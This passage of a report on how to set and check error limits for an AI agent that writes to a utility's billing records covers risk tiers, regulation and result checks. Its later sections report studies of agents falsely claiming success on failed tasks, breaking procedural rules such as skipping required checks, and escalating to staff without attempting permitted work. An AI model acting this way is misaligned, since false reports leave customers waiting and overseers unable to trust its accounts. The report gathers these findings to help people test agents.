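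The budgets are much too loose for the billing agent. If each of a million writes a year counts as one request, the customer-facing class allows 5,000 weighted failures, or 1,666 critical ones, which is more than all the disconnections and deletions the agent makes. Giving disconnections their own budget in the strictest class would still allow one wrongful disconnection in 3,000. Bajaj links that class to banking and consumer-protection rules but doesn't show how its budget follows from them. The worked example also miscalculates how much of the budget two serious failures in 100,000 credit requests use. It gives 50%, which triggers a warning, but Bajaj's own formula gives 5%, which counts as healthy.

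Both schemes assign one grade to a whole use. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) does the same, placing healthcare in its critical tier and the management of financial accounts one tier below. A single grade works for an agent that does one kind of task. For the billing agent, it would force the utility to test case notes and disconnections to the same standard, which would be too strict for the notes or too loose for the disconnections.

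### The billing agent's limits

From here on, the billing agent serves all the utility's customers and makes 1,000,000 writes a year, about 2,740 a day instead of the 1,000 used in the earlier calculations. A corrected meter reading counts as part of the refund that follows from it.

| Tier | Writes | Writes per year | Tolerated harmful writes per year | Error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case notes | 700,000 | 7,000 | 1% |
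| 2 | Contact-detail changes | 249,000 | 249 | 0.1% |
| 3 | Refunds | 50,000 | 5 | 0.01% |
| 4 | Disconnections and account deletions | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001% |

Managers choose the tolerated numbers, and the error limits follow by division. Staff can tolerate 7,000 bad notes a year because they correct most of them when they next open the account. The 249 harmful contact changes a year come to about one per working day, which a complaints team can handle. Five harmful refunds a year are few enough for somebody to investigate each one. The figure of 0.01 means one harmful write per century on average, or about a 1% chance in any given year.

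The error limit applies to harmful writes, but a test of the agent counts wrong ones, some of which the utility would catch in time. The two are related as follows:

Harmful writes per year = writes per year × share that are wrong × share of errors not caught and reversed

Setting the left side to the tolerated number and solving for the share that are wrong gives the limit the agent has to meet:

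**Limit on wrong writes = tolerated harmful writes per year ÷ (writes per year × share of errors not caught and reversed)**

Suppose an agent handles 50,000 refunds a year and at most 5 harmful ones are tolerable. If nobody catches any wrong refunds, the agent's error limit is 5 ÷ 50,000, or 0.01%. If safeguards catch and reverse 90% of them in time, the limit is 5 ÷ (50,000 × 0.1), or 0.1%. The agent may then get 50 refunds a year wrong, because the safeguards reverse 45 of them before they do damage. But if the safeguards catch only 60%, those 50 errors produce 20 harmful refunds, four times the tolerated number.

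So the utility has to measure the share rather than assume it. For human reviewers, Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting wrong proposals and counting how many the reviewers stop, with a further check to intercept any they miss.

Agents also correct some of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered unaided from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks. If the test compares the records at the end of each run with what they should be, the agent's own corrections have already lowered the measured error rate, and including a recovery rate in the formula would count them twice.

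For disconnections, an error counts as caught only if somebody stops it before the power goes off. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues more generally that detecting and reversing errors isn't enough when a harm is irreversible and exceeds what the organisation will tolerate. In those cases, the agent must either lack permission for the action or pass it to a separate process with its own authorisation.

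### Why one average accuracy figure misleads

Suppose the agent makes a million writes in a year and 300 of them, or 0.03%, are harmful. The tolerated numbers for the four tiers add up to about 7,254, or 0.73% of all writes, so the agent would easily pass a single overall limit set at 0.73%.

The average error rate is 0.03% regardless of which writes the 300 errors affect. If all 300 are case notes, the agent is well within its limit. If all are refunds, it has exceeded the limit sixty times over. If all are disconnections, the utility has wrongly cut off 300 households, and nearly a third of the agent's Tier 4 writes have done serious harm.

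Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. In their customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Refunds are only 5% of the billing agent's writes, but they could easily make up a larger share of its errors. The agent should therefore have to pass each tier separately. Hsu and colleagues apply a similar rule, withholding approval from an agent that fails any safety minimum, however good its average.

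### Errors over many steps

Accuracy per step is misleading in a similar way. If a refund requires 20 correct steps and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance of a correct refund is 0.999^20, or 98.0%, which would mean about 990 wrong refunds a year out of 50,000. To keep wrong refunds down to 0.01%, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.9995% of the time, or make one error in 200,000 steps.

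*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general formula for the chance of a flawless run as p^N, where N is the number of steps and p is the probability that each step is right. At 99% per step, that chance falls below one half after 69 steps. The paper treats the formula only as a baseline, because agents sometimes recover from an error and because the formula assumes that one error does not make the next more likely.

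That assumption looks doubtful. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) compared runs that contained an execution error, such as a malformed tool call, with runs that did not. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 61.5% of runs with an error and 90.9% of runs without one. Across five models, the gap ranged from 19 to 42 percentage points. Hard tasks probably explain some of the gap, since they cause both more tool errors and more failures. Still, errors that cluster in the same runs make the formula unreliable, and the true figure could be better or worse than 98.0%. The utility should measure how often the final record is right after a complete run, and use the formula only to judge whether a vendor's per-step figure is close to good enough.

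### An absolute cap on harm

The error limits in the billing agent's table come from absolute caps that managers set on the harm they would accept in a year. Under a cap, the allowed error rate falls as the agent does more work. If disconnections rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, the limit halves to 0.0005%, whereas a fixed rate would let the harm double.

Nobody can prove that a cap should be five harmful refunds a year rather than eight. A strict cap can also do harm. If staff now send 250 refunds a year to the wrong place and an agent would send 50, a utility that insists on a cap of five will keep the process that makes more errors.

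### Parity with the people now doing the work

Another way to set the limit is to require the agent to do at least as well as the staff it replaces. The utility then needs to know how often those staff make errors, which few organisations have measured.

The best figures on data-entry errors come from medical research, where clerks enter patient data into study databases. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008, after removing outliers. They distinguished three methods: one person typing from a form once, two people typing the same form independently, and abstraction, which means finding the data in medical records. *Quality control of phenotypic forms data* covers one large project, the Type 1 Diabetes Genetics Consortium.

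Two figures are closer to the billing agent's work. Enova Power's *Customer Experience & Public Safety* reports the billing accuracy of a utility in Ontario, where the Ontario Energy Board has had a billing accuracy target for all licensed electricity distributors since October 2014. *Victorian Retail Energy*, by the Australian Energy Council, an industry body, cites the regulator as finding that 141 of 12,718 disconnections in the first quarter of 2017 were wrongful.

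| Work | Share wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracting data from medical records | 6.57% of fields | Garza and colleagues |
| Typing from a form, once | 0.29% of fields | Garza and colleagues |
| Typing from a form, twice | 0.14% of fields | Garza and colleagues |
| Data entry in the diabetes project | 0.1% of fields | *Quality control of phenotypic forms data* |
| Utility bills, 2025 | 0.03% of bills | Enova Power |
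| Disconnections in Victoria, early 2017 | 1.1% of disconnections | Australian Energy Council |

These rates are hard to compare. The medical rates are per field, and a single contact change may involve five fields. At 0.29% per field, about 1.4% of such changes would contain an error, fourteen times the Tier 2 limit. Different ways of counting errors can also change a result by a factor of two or more, according to Garza and colleagues. Working out a new address from a rambling email is closer to abstraction than to typing, so the fairest human error rate for comparison may be well above 0.29%. Enova reported its own figure, which probably reflects billing software as much as clerks.

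The diabetes project held its staff to an error limit. Staff had to recertify if their accuracy was below 99.5%. Every quarter, the coordinating centre typed in 5% of the forms a second time. If more than 0.5% of entries on any type of form were wrong, the regional centre checked every form of that type from that quarter against the database. This happened only 27 times in the whole study. The utility could measure its own staff in the same way for a few months before the agent takes over, to get a baseline from its own customers and forms.

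Parity with the present process is a seriously flawed limit when that process is bad. At the Victorian rate, 1,000 disconnections a year would include 11 wrongful ones. *Energy disconnections cause serious harm* (2026), from the Energy and Water Ombudsman of New South Wales (EWON), links disconnection for non-payment to destabilised families and damaged health. The errors staff already make are a poor reason to let an agent make as many, and the process itself should be improved.

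### Expected cost

The utility can also ask at what error rate the agent stops saving money. Suppose automating a refund saves $4 in staff time, an error costs $400 to put right, and staff get 0.5% of refunds wrong. Staff errors then cost an average of $2 per refund. The agent's errors can cost up to $6 per refund, the $2 plus the $4 saved, before the utility is worse off. Dividing $6 by $400 gives a limit of 1.5%. In general:

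Break-even error rate = staff error rate + saving per write ÷ cost per error

This is 150 times looser than the cap of 0.01%. Over 50,000 refunds a year, it allows 750 errors, compared with 250 by staff and five under the cap. The 500 extra errors would cost the utility all of the $200,000 it saves in staff time, and 500 more customers would have a refund go wrong.

As long as automation saves money, the break-even error rate is higher than the staff's error rate, however expensive an error is. An agent held to the break-even rate therefore never has to make fewer errors than the people it replaces. Automation stops saving money at that rate, so it is a poor target even for a utility that cares only about money. For example, at an error rate of 1.5%, a check that costs $1 per refund and catches half the errors would save $3.

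The result also depends on whose losses are counted. Victorian retailers paid A$442,976 to 201 customers for wrongful disconnections in 2023–24, an average of about A$2,200. If a wrongful disconnection cost the billing utility $2,200 and automation again saved $4, the break-even rate would be about 1.3%. AGL had to pay one customer far more, A$56,612, after cutting off the gas for nearly four months, according to the Essential Services Commission's *Regulator awards customer $56,000 after AGL cut off gas* (2018). These figures cover only what retailers paid, and the harm to a household that loses power to a ventilator may never appear in the utility's accounts.

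### Choosing a method for each tier

The table below applies the three methods to refunds and disconnections, treating all 1,000 Tier 4 writes as disconnections.

| Method | Limit for refunds | Harmful refunds per year | Limit for disconnections | Wrongful disconnections per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap | 0.01% | 5 | 0.001% | 0.01 |
| Parity with staff | 0.5% | 250 | 1.1% | 11 |
| Expected cost | 1.5% | 750 | 1.3% | 13 |

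Using expected cost to set the error limit is defensible where the utility pays for nearly all of its own mistakes, can reverse them and knows roughly what they cost. Case notes meet these conditions. A misfiled note wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, and few customers will notice if the utility chooses to pay for those minutes rather than for a better agent.

Parity with staff is a suitable limit for contact details if the utility has measured its staff's error rate and finds it acceptable. The utility could then reasonably defend a limit looser than 0.1%. Parity is also a sensible minimum in the other tiers, and it is a legal requirement wherever the rules say the new process must be as accurate as the old one.

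For disconnections, a cap is the only acceptable method, because the other two both allow more than ten households a year to be wrongly disconnected. The cap on refunds is harder to defend, since it is 50 times stricter than what staff achieve. The best argument for it is that a single fault in the agent, unlike a clerk's slip, can repeat across thousands of refunds. The cap is also less strict than it looks, because if safeguards catch 90% of errors, the agent can get up to 0.1% of refunds wrong and still meet it. If an agent still makes between five and 250 harmful refunds, the managers who set the cap should openly reconsider it, including why they have never applied it to staff, and write down their reasons before the next test.

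## Checking the limits against law and sector rules

The utility's managers chose the billing agent's limits themselves, and no AI law prevents this for most of its writes. Such laws rarely specify a maximum error rate, but some require a company to set one in advance and test against it. One draft rule would bar language models from certain tasks however well they perform. The utility's lawyers should check each tier against the law before testing starts, because a test is useless if the law doesn't allow its pass mark.

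### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes detailed duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A utility in the EU that builds its own billing agent is therefore a provider.

Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The billing agent's limit of one harmful refund in 10,000 is such a threshold if the utility writes it down before the first run. Article 15 requires the system to consistently maintain an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

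The Act gives no numbers for either article. A provider that declares 95% accuracy has met the duty to declare it, but may still have to convince a regulator that 95% is appropriate. A company buying an agent should ask for the declared accuracy on each type of write as well as the overall figure.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Some high-risk systems are parts of products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Others stand alone and serve purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. The areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review (2026). An agent that screens job applicants is therefore high-risk, but one that books meeting rooms is not. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks in the listed areas, unless the system profiles people.

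The billing agent is probably not high-risk, even though it works for an energy company. The infrastructure entry covers safety components, for example in the supply of water and gas, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the newsletter datalawgy. Neither issuing refunds nor cutting off customers who haven't paid protects the network. But the agent could become high-risk if the utility also had it judge which customers can afford a payment plan, because Annex III covers creditworthiness assessments. According to the Act's preamble, these assessments can determine who gets electricity.

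The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, should eventually clarify such cases. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, adding a human reviewer does not change whether a system is high-risk under the draft. The billing agent's tiers follow the same principle.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July and moved the start date to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

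### Draft Annex 22 on medicines manufacturing

Companies that make medicines for the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules meant to keep every batch safe and consistent. From July to October 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on *Annex 22*, a proposed addition to those rules. The six-page draft covers acceptance testing in more detail than the AI Act does.

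It applies to trained models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An example is a model that inspects filled vials and rejects the faulty ones. Before testing, someone who knows the process well must describe what the model will do and what inputs it will receive, including rare ones. Where it makes sense, the company divides the inputs into subgroups, such as types of defect. An expert in the process then sets the pass marks, which may differ between subgroups, and the company approves them before the test. For the billing agent, each tier would be a subgroup, and refunds to customers who share a surname might be another.

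Clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The agent must therefore do at least as well as staff on every task, even where errors do little harm. If the utility's staff get 0.5% of case notes wrong, the agent's 1% limit for notes would break the clause, although the managers had good reasons to tolerate more errors there. The limit for refunds would comply easily.

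The clause compares the model with the whole process, which may include more than one person. If a clerk gets 0.5% of refunds wrong and a supervisor catches half of those errors, the process has an error rate of 0.25%, and an agent that replaces both people has to match that rate.

The clause therefore requires a measured baseline. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations lack one. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from the drug industry's international association, warns that regulators may hold software to a higher standard than people, and that companies need to measure human performance to set the same standard for both. ISPE (2025), a society of pharmaceutical engineers, accepts the principle of clause 4.3 but notes that AI may change a process so much that no direct comparison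 is possible. For example, once an agent answers within seconds, the utility may receive many more doubtful refund requests than its staff ever handled.

### Independent test data

Under the draft, nobody may use the test data to develop the model. A company can collect the data after training has finished, or set it aside before training starts and keep it where the developers have no access. The company must log every access, keep no copies elsewhere, and record when and how often it uses the data for testing. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the model. If the company is too small to avoid this, they should do so only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen the data.

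The test data must represent the full range of expected inputs, with enough cases in each subgroup for adequate statistical confidence. The company must also verify that the expected answers are correct, for instance by having several experts check them independently. The draft advises against using generative AI to produce test data or answers.

The utility writes the instructions and tool descriptions for its billing agent, though it doesn't train the underlying model. If a developer adds a sentence to the instructions because the agent failed a test request, that request has become part of development. The agent's success on it the next day is weak evidence of how the agent will handle new requests.

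Drapeau argues that companies can't prove independence for a language model because they can't inspect the enormous body of text it learned from. This is a serious problem for published material, such as textbook cases, but a smaller one for the utility, which can use requests that customers sent after the developer finished training the model. The draft explicitly accepts data collected after training. The utility would still need the developer to confirm when training ended, and would have to repeat this for each new version.

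### Why the draft excludes language models

Draft Annex 22 covers only models that stay the same during use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. Language models often give different outputs for the same input, because the software that runs them usually picks each word partly at random. The draft therefore says that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In less critical work, they may be used only if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that the output is suitable. Drapeau notes that the draft never uses the word "agent", but the exclusion still covers an agent that runs on a language model. Under the draft, a manufacturer could not let such an agent correct the records of a critical production step, whatever its test score.

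Inspectors care about identical outputs because they want to know that a model that rejects a cracked vial in the test will reject the same vial on the production line. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026), compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's AI tool that graded the seriousness of production problems, with staff approving each grade. The tool rated every problem at one site as medium or low, though some should have been high. It had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. Nobody noticed until a review compared several months of grades.

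Drapeau adds that manufacturers already control many things that vary, including staff and laboratory tests on living cells. Drapeau thinks the stronger objections to language models concern what a company can't see or control. The draft suggests that a model should flag a case as undecided when its confidence is low, but a language model can give a high probability to a fluent sentence that is false. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. The supplier may also change the model without the manufacturer noticing. These problems seem better grounds for caution than variation, which a company can at least measure by running the same test many times. They would also remain if a language model always gave the same answer.

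The draft lets companies test a permitted model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. They must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as they would for any manual task, and may have to check every output. Bhandari considers this the harder part, because most teams have far more practice testing software than showing that a reviewer is consistent.

### The argument for a rule based on risk

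ISPE asked the regulators to allow language models in critical applications where a manufacturer has rigorously evaluated them and can justify the risk. It also objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, because the draft does not define "direct" impact and existing international guidance already uses three levels. IFPMA called the draft prescriptive and restrictive, and noted that the annexes are regulation, not just guidance, and that other countries may adopt them through PIC/S.

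A rule based on risk would suit agents better than a ban on a type of technology, for the same reason that grading by consequence suits them. But such a rule only works if regulators can demand good evidence, and ISPE also asked them to remove much of the detail on evidence. ISPE would cut the section on independent test data to little more than its first sentence. It also proposed measures for language models that include coherence, or logical consistency, which is little help in judging whether a batch record is correct. Regulators would have reason not to grant both requests together.

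The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group is drafting the annex, is reconsidering the exclusion. EMA (2026) reported in February that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments. Many commenters opposed categorical bans on technologies such as language models, according to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026). The group's chair, Brendan Cuddy, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the group would decide whether to judge models by their impact on patients and products instead of by whether their outputs vary.

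EMA then held a workshop, with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed one for the drafting group on 1 July. Its questions to experts, in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), suggest that it has not decided to drop the exclusion altogether. EMA asked what evidence would show that guardrails (controls that block or catch bad outputs) are reliable, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI under any combination of guardrails and human oversight.

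The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. In February, EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 instead.

Manufacturers in the United States face no equivalent ban. Drapeau describes draft guidance from January 2025 in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use. Existing duties apply in the meantime. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

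### Banks

Bank supervisors publish guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from a wrong or misused model. In April 2026 US regulators replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. Banks are to control them through general risk management instead. A US bank whose agent issues refunds therefore has no model-risk guidance written for that agent, but the bank is still liable under the usual payment and consumer rules if the money goes to the wrong person.

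The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has no such exclusion. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The statement's definition of a model is broad enough to include language models. The regulator expects banks to keep a list of their models, grade them by importance and complexity, and have people independent of the developers validate them. The statement sets no acceptance threshold for an agent's writes, so a British bank has to choose one and defend it to its supervisor.

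### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore published a governance framework specifically for AI agents. It is voluntary and, like the AI Act, sets no error rates. It advises companies to check whether an agent completes the whole task, follows company policy and calls the right tools with the right inputs. It also recommends testing agents repeatedly, with varied data and in conditions close to real use. If several agents work together, it recommends testing them both separately and as a group.

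Checking the billing agent's tool calls matters because the agent can make a mistake and still issue the correct refund. It might open three other customers' accounts before finding the right one, and a test of only the final balance would miss this.

### What the utility may decide for itself

For case notes, contact details and refunds, the utility can generally choose its own tiers, limits and methods. Where a regulator has set a number, the utility may be stricter but not looser. Ontario's target, for example, is 98% accurate bills. A distributor there could meet the target with one bill in 50 wrong, so its managers would still need a tighter limit.

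The utility has much less freedom over disconnections. Its limit of 0.01 wrongful disconnections a year is a planning figure and gives it no right to disconnect anyone wrongly. AGL, the Australian retailer, paid penalties over a single customer, and a good company-wide average would hardly have helped it. Nor can the utility offset a missed notice to a household on life support with thousands of notices that arrived on time.

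EU data protection law also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Cutting off a customer's power probably counts. Such a decision needs a specific legal basis, such as necessity for a contract, and the customer must normally be able to have a person review it. That duty applies however low the error rate is. Regulators can also set conditions for a particular agent, as Utah did in its agreement on prescription renewals.

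The lawyers should add any legal requirement to the table of limits, next to the managers' figure, and the stricter of the two becomes the pass mark. If the law requires human review or forbids the agent from writing to the record, the utility should change the agent's permissions before testing.

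## Deciding what counts as a failed write and checking for it

The utility now has a pass mark for each tier. To count wrong refunds and compare the total with the pass mark, it needs a result check, which decides whether each test run passed or failed. Testers call this an oracle.

### Agreeing on the right answer first

Experienced clerks can disagree about what the agent should have done, for example whether to refund the customer's card or credit the next bill. The utility should settle these questions before it sees the agent's output, just as it sets the pass mark before the first run.

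Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, proposes settling them even earlier, before anyone writes the agent's instructions. The team first writes a contract stating what the system must and must not do, how to measure both, and who is responsible for the remaining risk. It then writes tests that the current system fails and improves the system until they pass. Anyone who changes a pass mark has to justify the change, and every failure in live use becomes a permanent test. Liang has no results yet showing that projects run this way do better. The case for using this approach for writes is still strong, because an error rate means little until people agree on what counts as an error.

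The utility could ask two clerks to independently write down the correct outcome for each of the same 200 past requests. Where they disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and managers should clarify it before testing the agent. The final acceptance test needs different requests that the developers have not seen.

### Comparing the records before and after

The customer billed for a reading of 8,410 instead of 8,140 was charged for 270 extra units and, at $0.20 a unit, paid $54 too much. The right outcome is a reading of 8,140 and one refund of $54 to the card used to pay the bill.

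*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a way to check such outcomes automatically. It tested agents on copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. A program saves every table before and after the run, then lists each row the agent added, deleted or changed. Each task has conditions that specify the table, the type of change, the values and the number of rows. Any change that no condition accounts for reduces the score to zero, even if the agent did everything the user asked. The only exemptions are fields such as the time of the last update, which change whenever anything else does.

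The refund passes only if the agent changes one row in the readings table and adds one row to the refunds table, with the right account, amount and card. Counting the rows catches a duplicate refund, and the ban on other changes catches an agent that also overwrites the customer's phone number. Somebody should review the list of exempt fields carefully, because the agent can write anything in those fields without failing the check.

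*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some researchers run the tool calls and examine the results because format checks miss wrong values. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports such errors in simulated airline bookings. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100, and Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a user with a budget of $1,000.

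### Rules that leave no trace in the final records

The billing agent must verify a customer's identity before it issues a refund or changes an address. If it skips this step and the customer is genuine, the records will look correct, even though the agent would have paid an impostor in the same way.

The result check therefore also has to read the log of tool calls. For the $54 refund, a short program can confirm that a successful identity check on the same account came before the first write, that the refund did not exceed what the customer had paid, and that the agent did not open anyone else's account.

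Agents often break such rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, got a perfect score for the outcome. The model broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. Some violations were minor, such as adding $248 and $259 without the required calculator. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three newer models on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved a violation. GPT-5 did the grading, so its mistakes affect that range.

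The utility should decide in advance which violations make a write count as failed. A refund issued without an identity check should fail even if the final records are correct, but one issued without using the calculator need not fail if the amount is right.

### Rejected writes, missing writes and needless escalations

A tool can report success for a refund that never goes through, for instance because the payment service later rejects an expired card. The check should look for the $54 in the payment service's own ledger, not in the reply the agent received. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that clinical agents sent orders to an address where the record server would have rejected them. The benchmark still returned success messages to the agents because it confirms writes without carrying them out.

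An agent can also omit a write or pass the request to a person for no good reason. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user asked to return two orders and the agent transferred the user to a human without attempting the returns. The benchmark counted the run as a pass because the database had not changed and nothing in the scoring required the returns.

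Neither outcome is a wrong write, so neither counts towards the error limit. But each needs its own limit, because an agent that escalated every request would never issue a wrong refund and would be useless. The utility also has to calculate the error rate as a share of refunds issued, not of all requests. Suppose 10,000 customers ask for refunds, the agent issues 6,000 and escalates the rest, and 6 of the refunds are wrong. The error rate is 6 in 6,000, or 0.1%. Dividing by all the requests gives 0.06%, and that figure would fall further if the agent escalated more requests, even if its refunds were no more accurate.

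The table shows how the $54 request could go wrong and how the utility would record each case.

| What the agent does | What reveals it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds another customer with the same surname | The expected row is missing and an unexpected one is present | Wrong write |
| Refunds $54 twice | Two new refund rows instead of one | Wrong write |
| Refunds the right customer without an identity check | The log of tool calls | Wrong write, by the utility's own rule |
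| Sends a refund that the payment service rejects | No refund in the payment ledger | Omitted write |
| Corrects the reading but forgets the refund | Only one of the two changes is present | Omitted write |
| Passes the customer to staff, though the rules let it pay | No changes, and a transfer in the log | Needless escalation |

The test set should include requests where the right outcome is no refund, such as one from a customer whose bill is correct. Any refund in those cases is a wrong write.

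### Why the agent's own report is not evidence

An agent that refunds the wrong customer will usually report a successful refund, because the text it is working from contains no sign of the mistake. It may also report success when the records show no refund at all.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task it failed, in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. In the airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in nearly half of the runs the benchmark marked as failed, or about one in ten of all runs in those two areas. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the state of the system, they did so in only 3% of failed runs, though one set of tasks can't show that the user's checks caused the difference.

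The airline figure may be somewhat too high, because the airline tasks contain errors of their own, and some agents that the benchmark failed may have been right to claim success. But Advani found the same pattern in AppWorld, a separate set of tasks involving personal apps. Coding agents there record in a database whether they succeeded. In 76% of the failed runs where they recorded an answer, that answer was "success". (This covers only agent designs that sometimes admit failure, since the others always report success on finishing.)

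A false report is worth recording separately because a customer who is wrongly told that a refund is on its way will wait, rather than ask again as they would if told it had failed.

### What the test environment must reproduce

Every run should start from the same data, or the comparison will include changes that other runs made. The copy should also accept and reject the same requests as the production system, which Pysklo and colleagues checked by testing their copies against the real services. They left out notifications, which the agent cannot see. The utility can't leave them out, because a letter to the wrong address is a write. Its test system needs a dummy outbox and a dummy payment service that record everything the agent sends without delivering it.

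Permissions are easy to get wrong. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, acknowledges that its sandboxes do not fully reproduce cloud permissions, systems with many users, long-running services or company policy controls. PocketOS lost its database through a token that allowed far more than its owner realized, and a test with a properly restricted token would not have exposed the danger. The billing agent's test credentials should therefore have exactly the same permissions as its production credentials, including any granted by mistake.

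The test environment should also fail occasionally. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults, such as failed tool calls, with a probability of 20%. Most models handled these well, and many had more trouble with reworded instructions. For refunds, the most important fault to test is a lost reply. The payment service issues the $54 but its confirmation never arrives, so an agent that tries again may pay the customer twice.

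### Errors in the answer key

A result check compares what the agent did with an answer key, and keys contain mistakes. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, reports faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench. One key included a $150 certificate for a delayed passenger, although the airline's rules allowed this only after a change or cancellation. Another included a charge for bags that should have been free. Several accepted only one sequence of steps or one outcome where the rules allowed more. The instructions also lacked detail in 31 of the tasks. In one, a user with two credit cards asked to pay with "the credit card", and the key accepted only one of them.

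Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and clarified the instructions, while other researchers removed the faulty tasks. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) removed them for GPT-4o, and Princeton's *Benchmark* pages rank 13 agents on all 50 tasks and 13 on the 26 clean ones.

| Agent | Original tasks | Repaired set | Repair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | Tasks corrected | Cuadron and colleagues |
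| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | Tasks corrected | Cuadron and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | Tasks corrected | Cuadron and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 42.4% | 60.0% | Faulty tasks removed | *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* |
| Average of 13 agents | 44% | 62% | Faulty tasks removed | Princeton |

Of the three models Cuadron and colleagues tested, GPT-5 had the lowest original score and the highest corrected score, so a buyer relying on the original scores would have ranked it last. Some of the increase may be due to an easier test, since the instructions were clearer and the removed tasks may have been harder than the rest.

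Faults in a benchmark can also raise an agent's score. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, invalid tasks lowered the scores of strong models, while the original scoring raised those of weak models by passing some empty or malformed outputs. Answer keys also go out of date. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 28 tasks, about a third of the total, needed repair in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents. In 57% of those, the checker did not match the instructions, and 43% had broken because something outside the test had changed, such as a software package or a web page. The utility's answer keys will likewise become wrong when its tariffs change.

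These error rates are far too high for the utility, and even a much better answer key would be inadequate. Suppose the utility tests 10,000 refunds and 1% of the answers in the key are wrong. An agent exactly at the 0.01% limit would make one real error, but the 100 wrong answers could add another 100 failures. Staff can find those cases by reading the failures. A wrong answer that the agent matches is more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to reread a pass. This could happen if both answers count the red decimal digits on a meter as whole units. If the agent matched all 100 wrong answers, the test would show no failures although the true error rate was 1%, a hundred times the limit. **A test whose answer key is wrong 1% of the time therefore cannot confirm a 0.01% limit**, however many requests it contains.

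Even with double typing, about 14 of 10,000 one-field answers would be wrong at the 0.14% error rate that Garza and colleagues found. A better method is to start with a correct account and have a program introduce a known mistake, such as changing 8,140 to 8,410. The right answer is then known from how the program made the test. The utility still needs real requests, because planted mistakes include only those somebody thought of. For real requests, staff should recheck a random sample of passes as well as the failures, because correcting the key only where the agent failed can only raise its score.

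### Language models as judges

Some results are hard to check with a program, such as whether a case note accurately summarises a phone call. For these, developers often have a second language model read the run and decide whether it passed.

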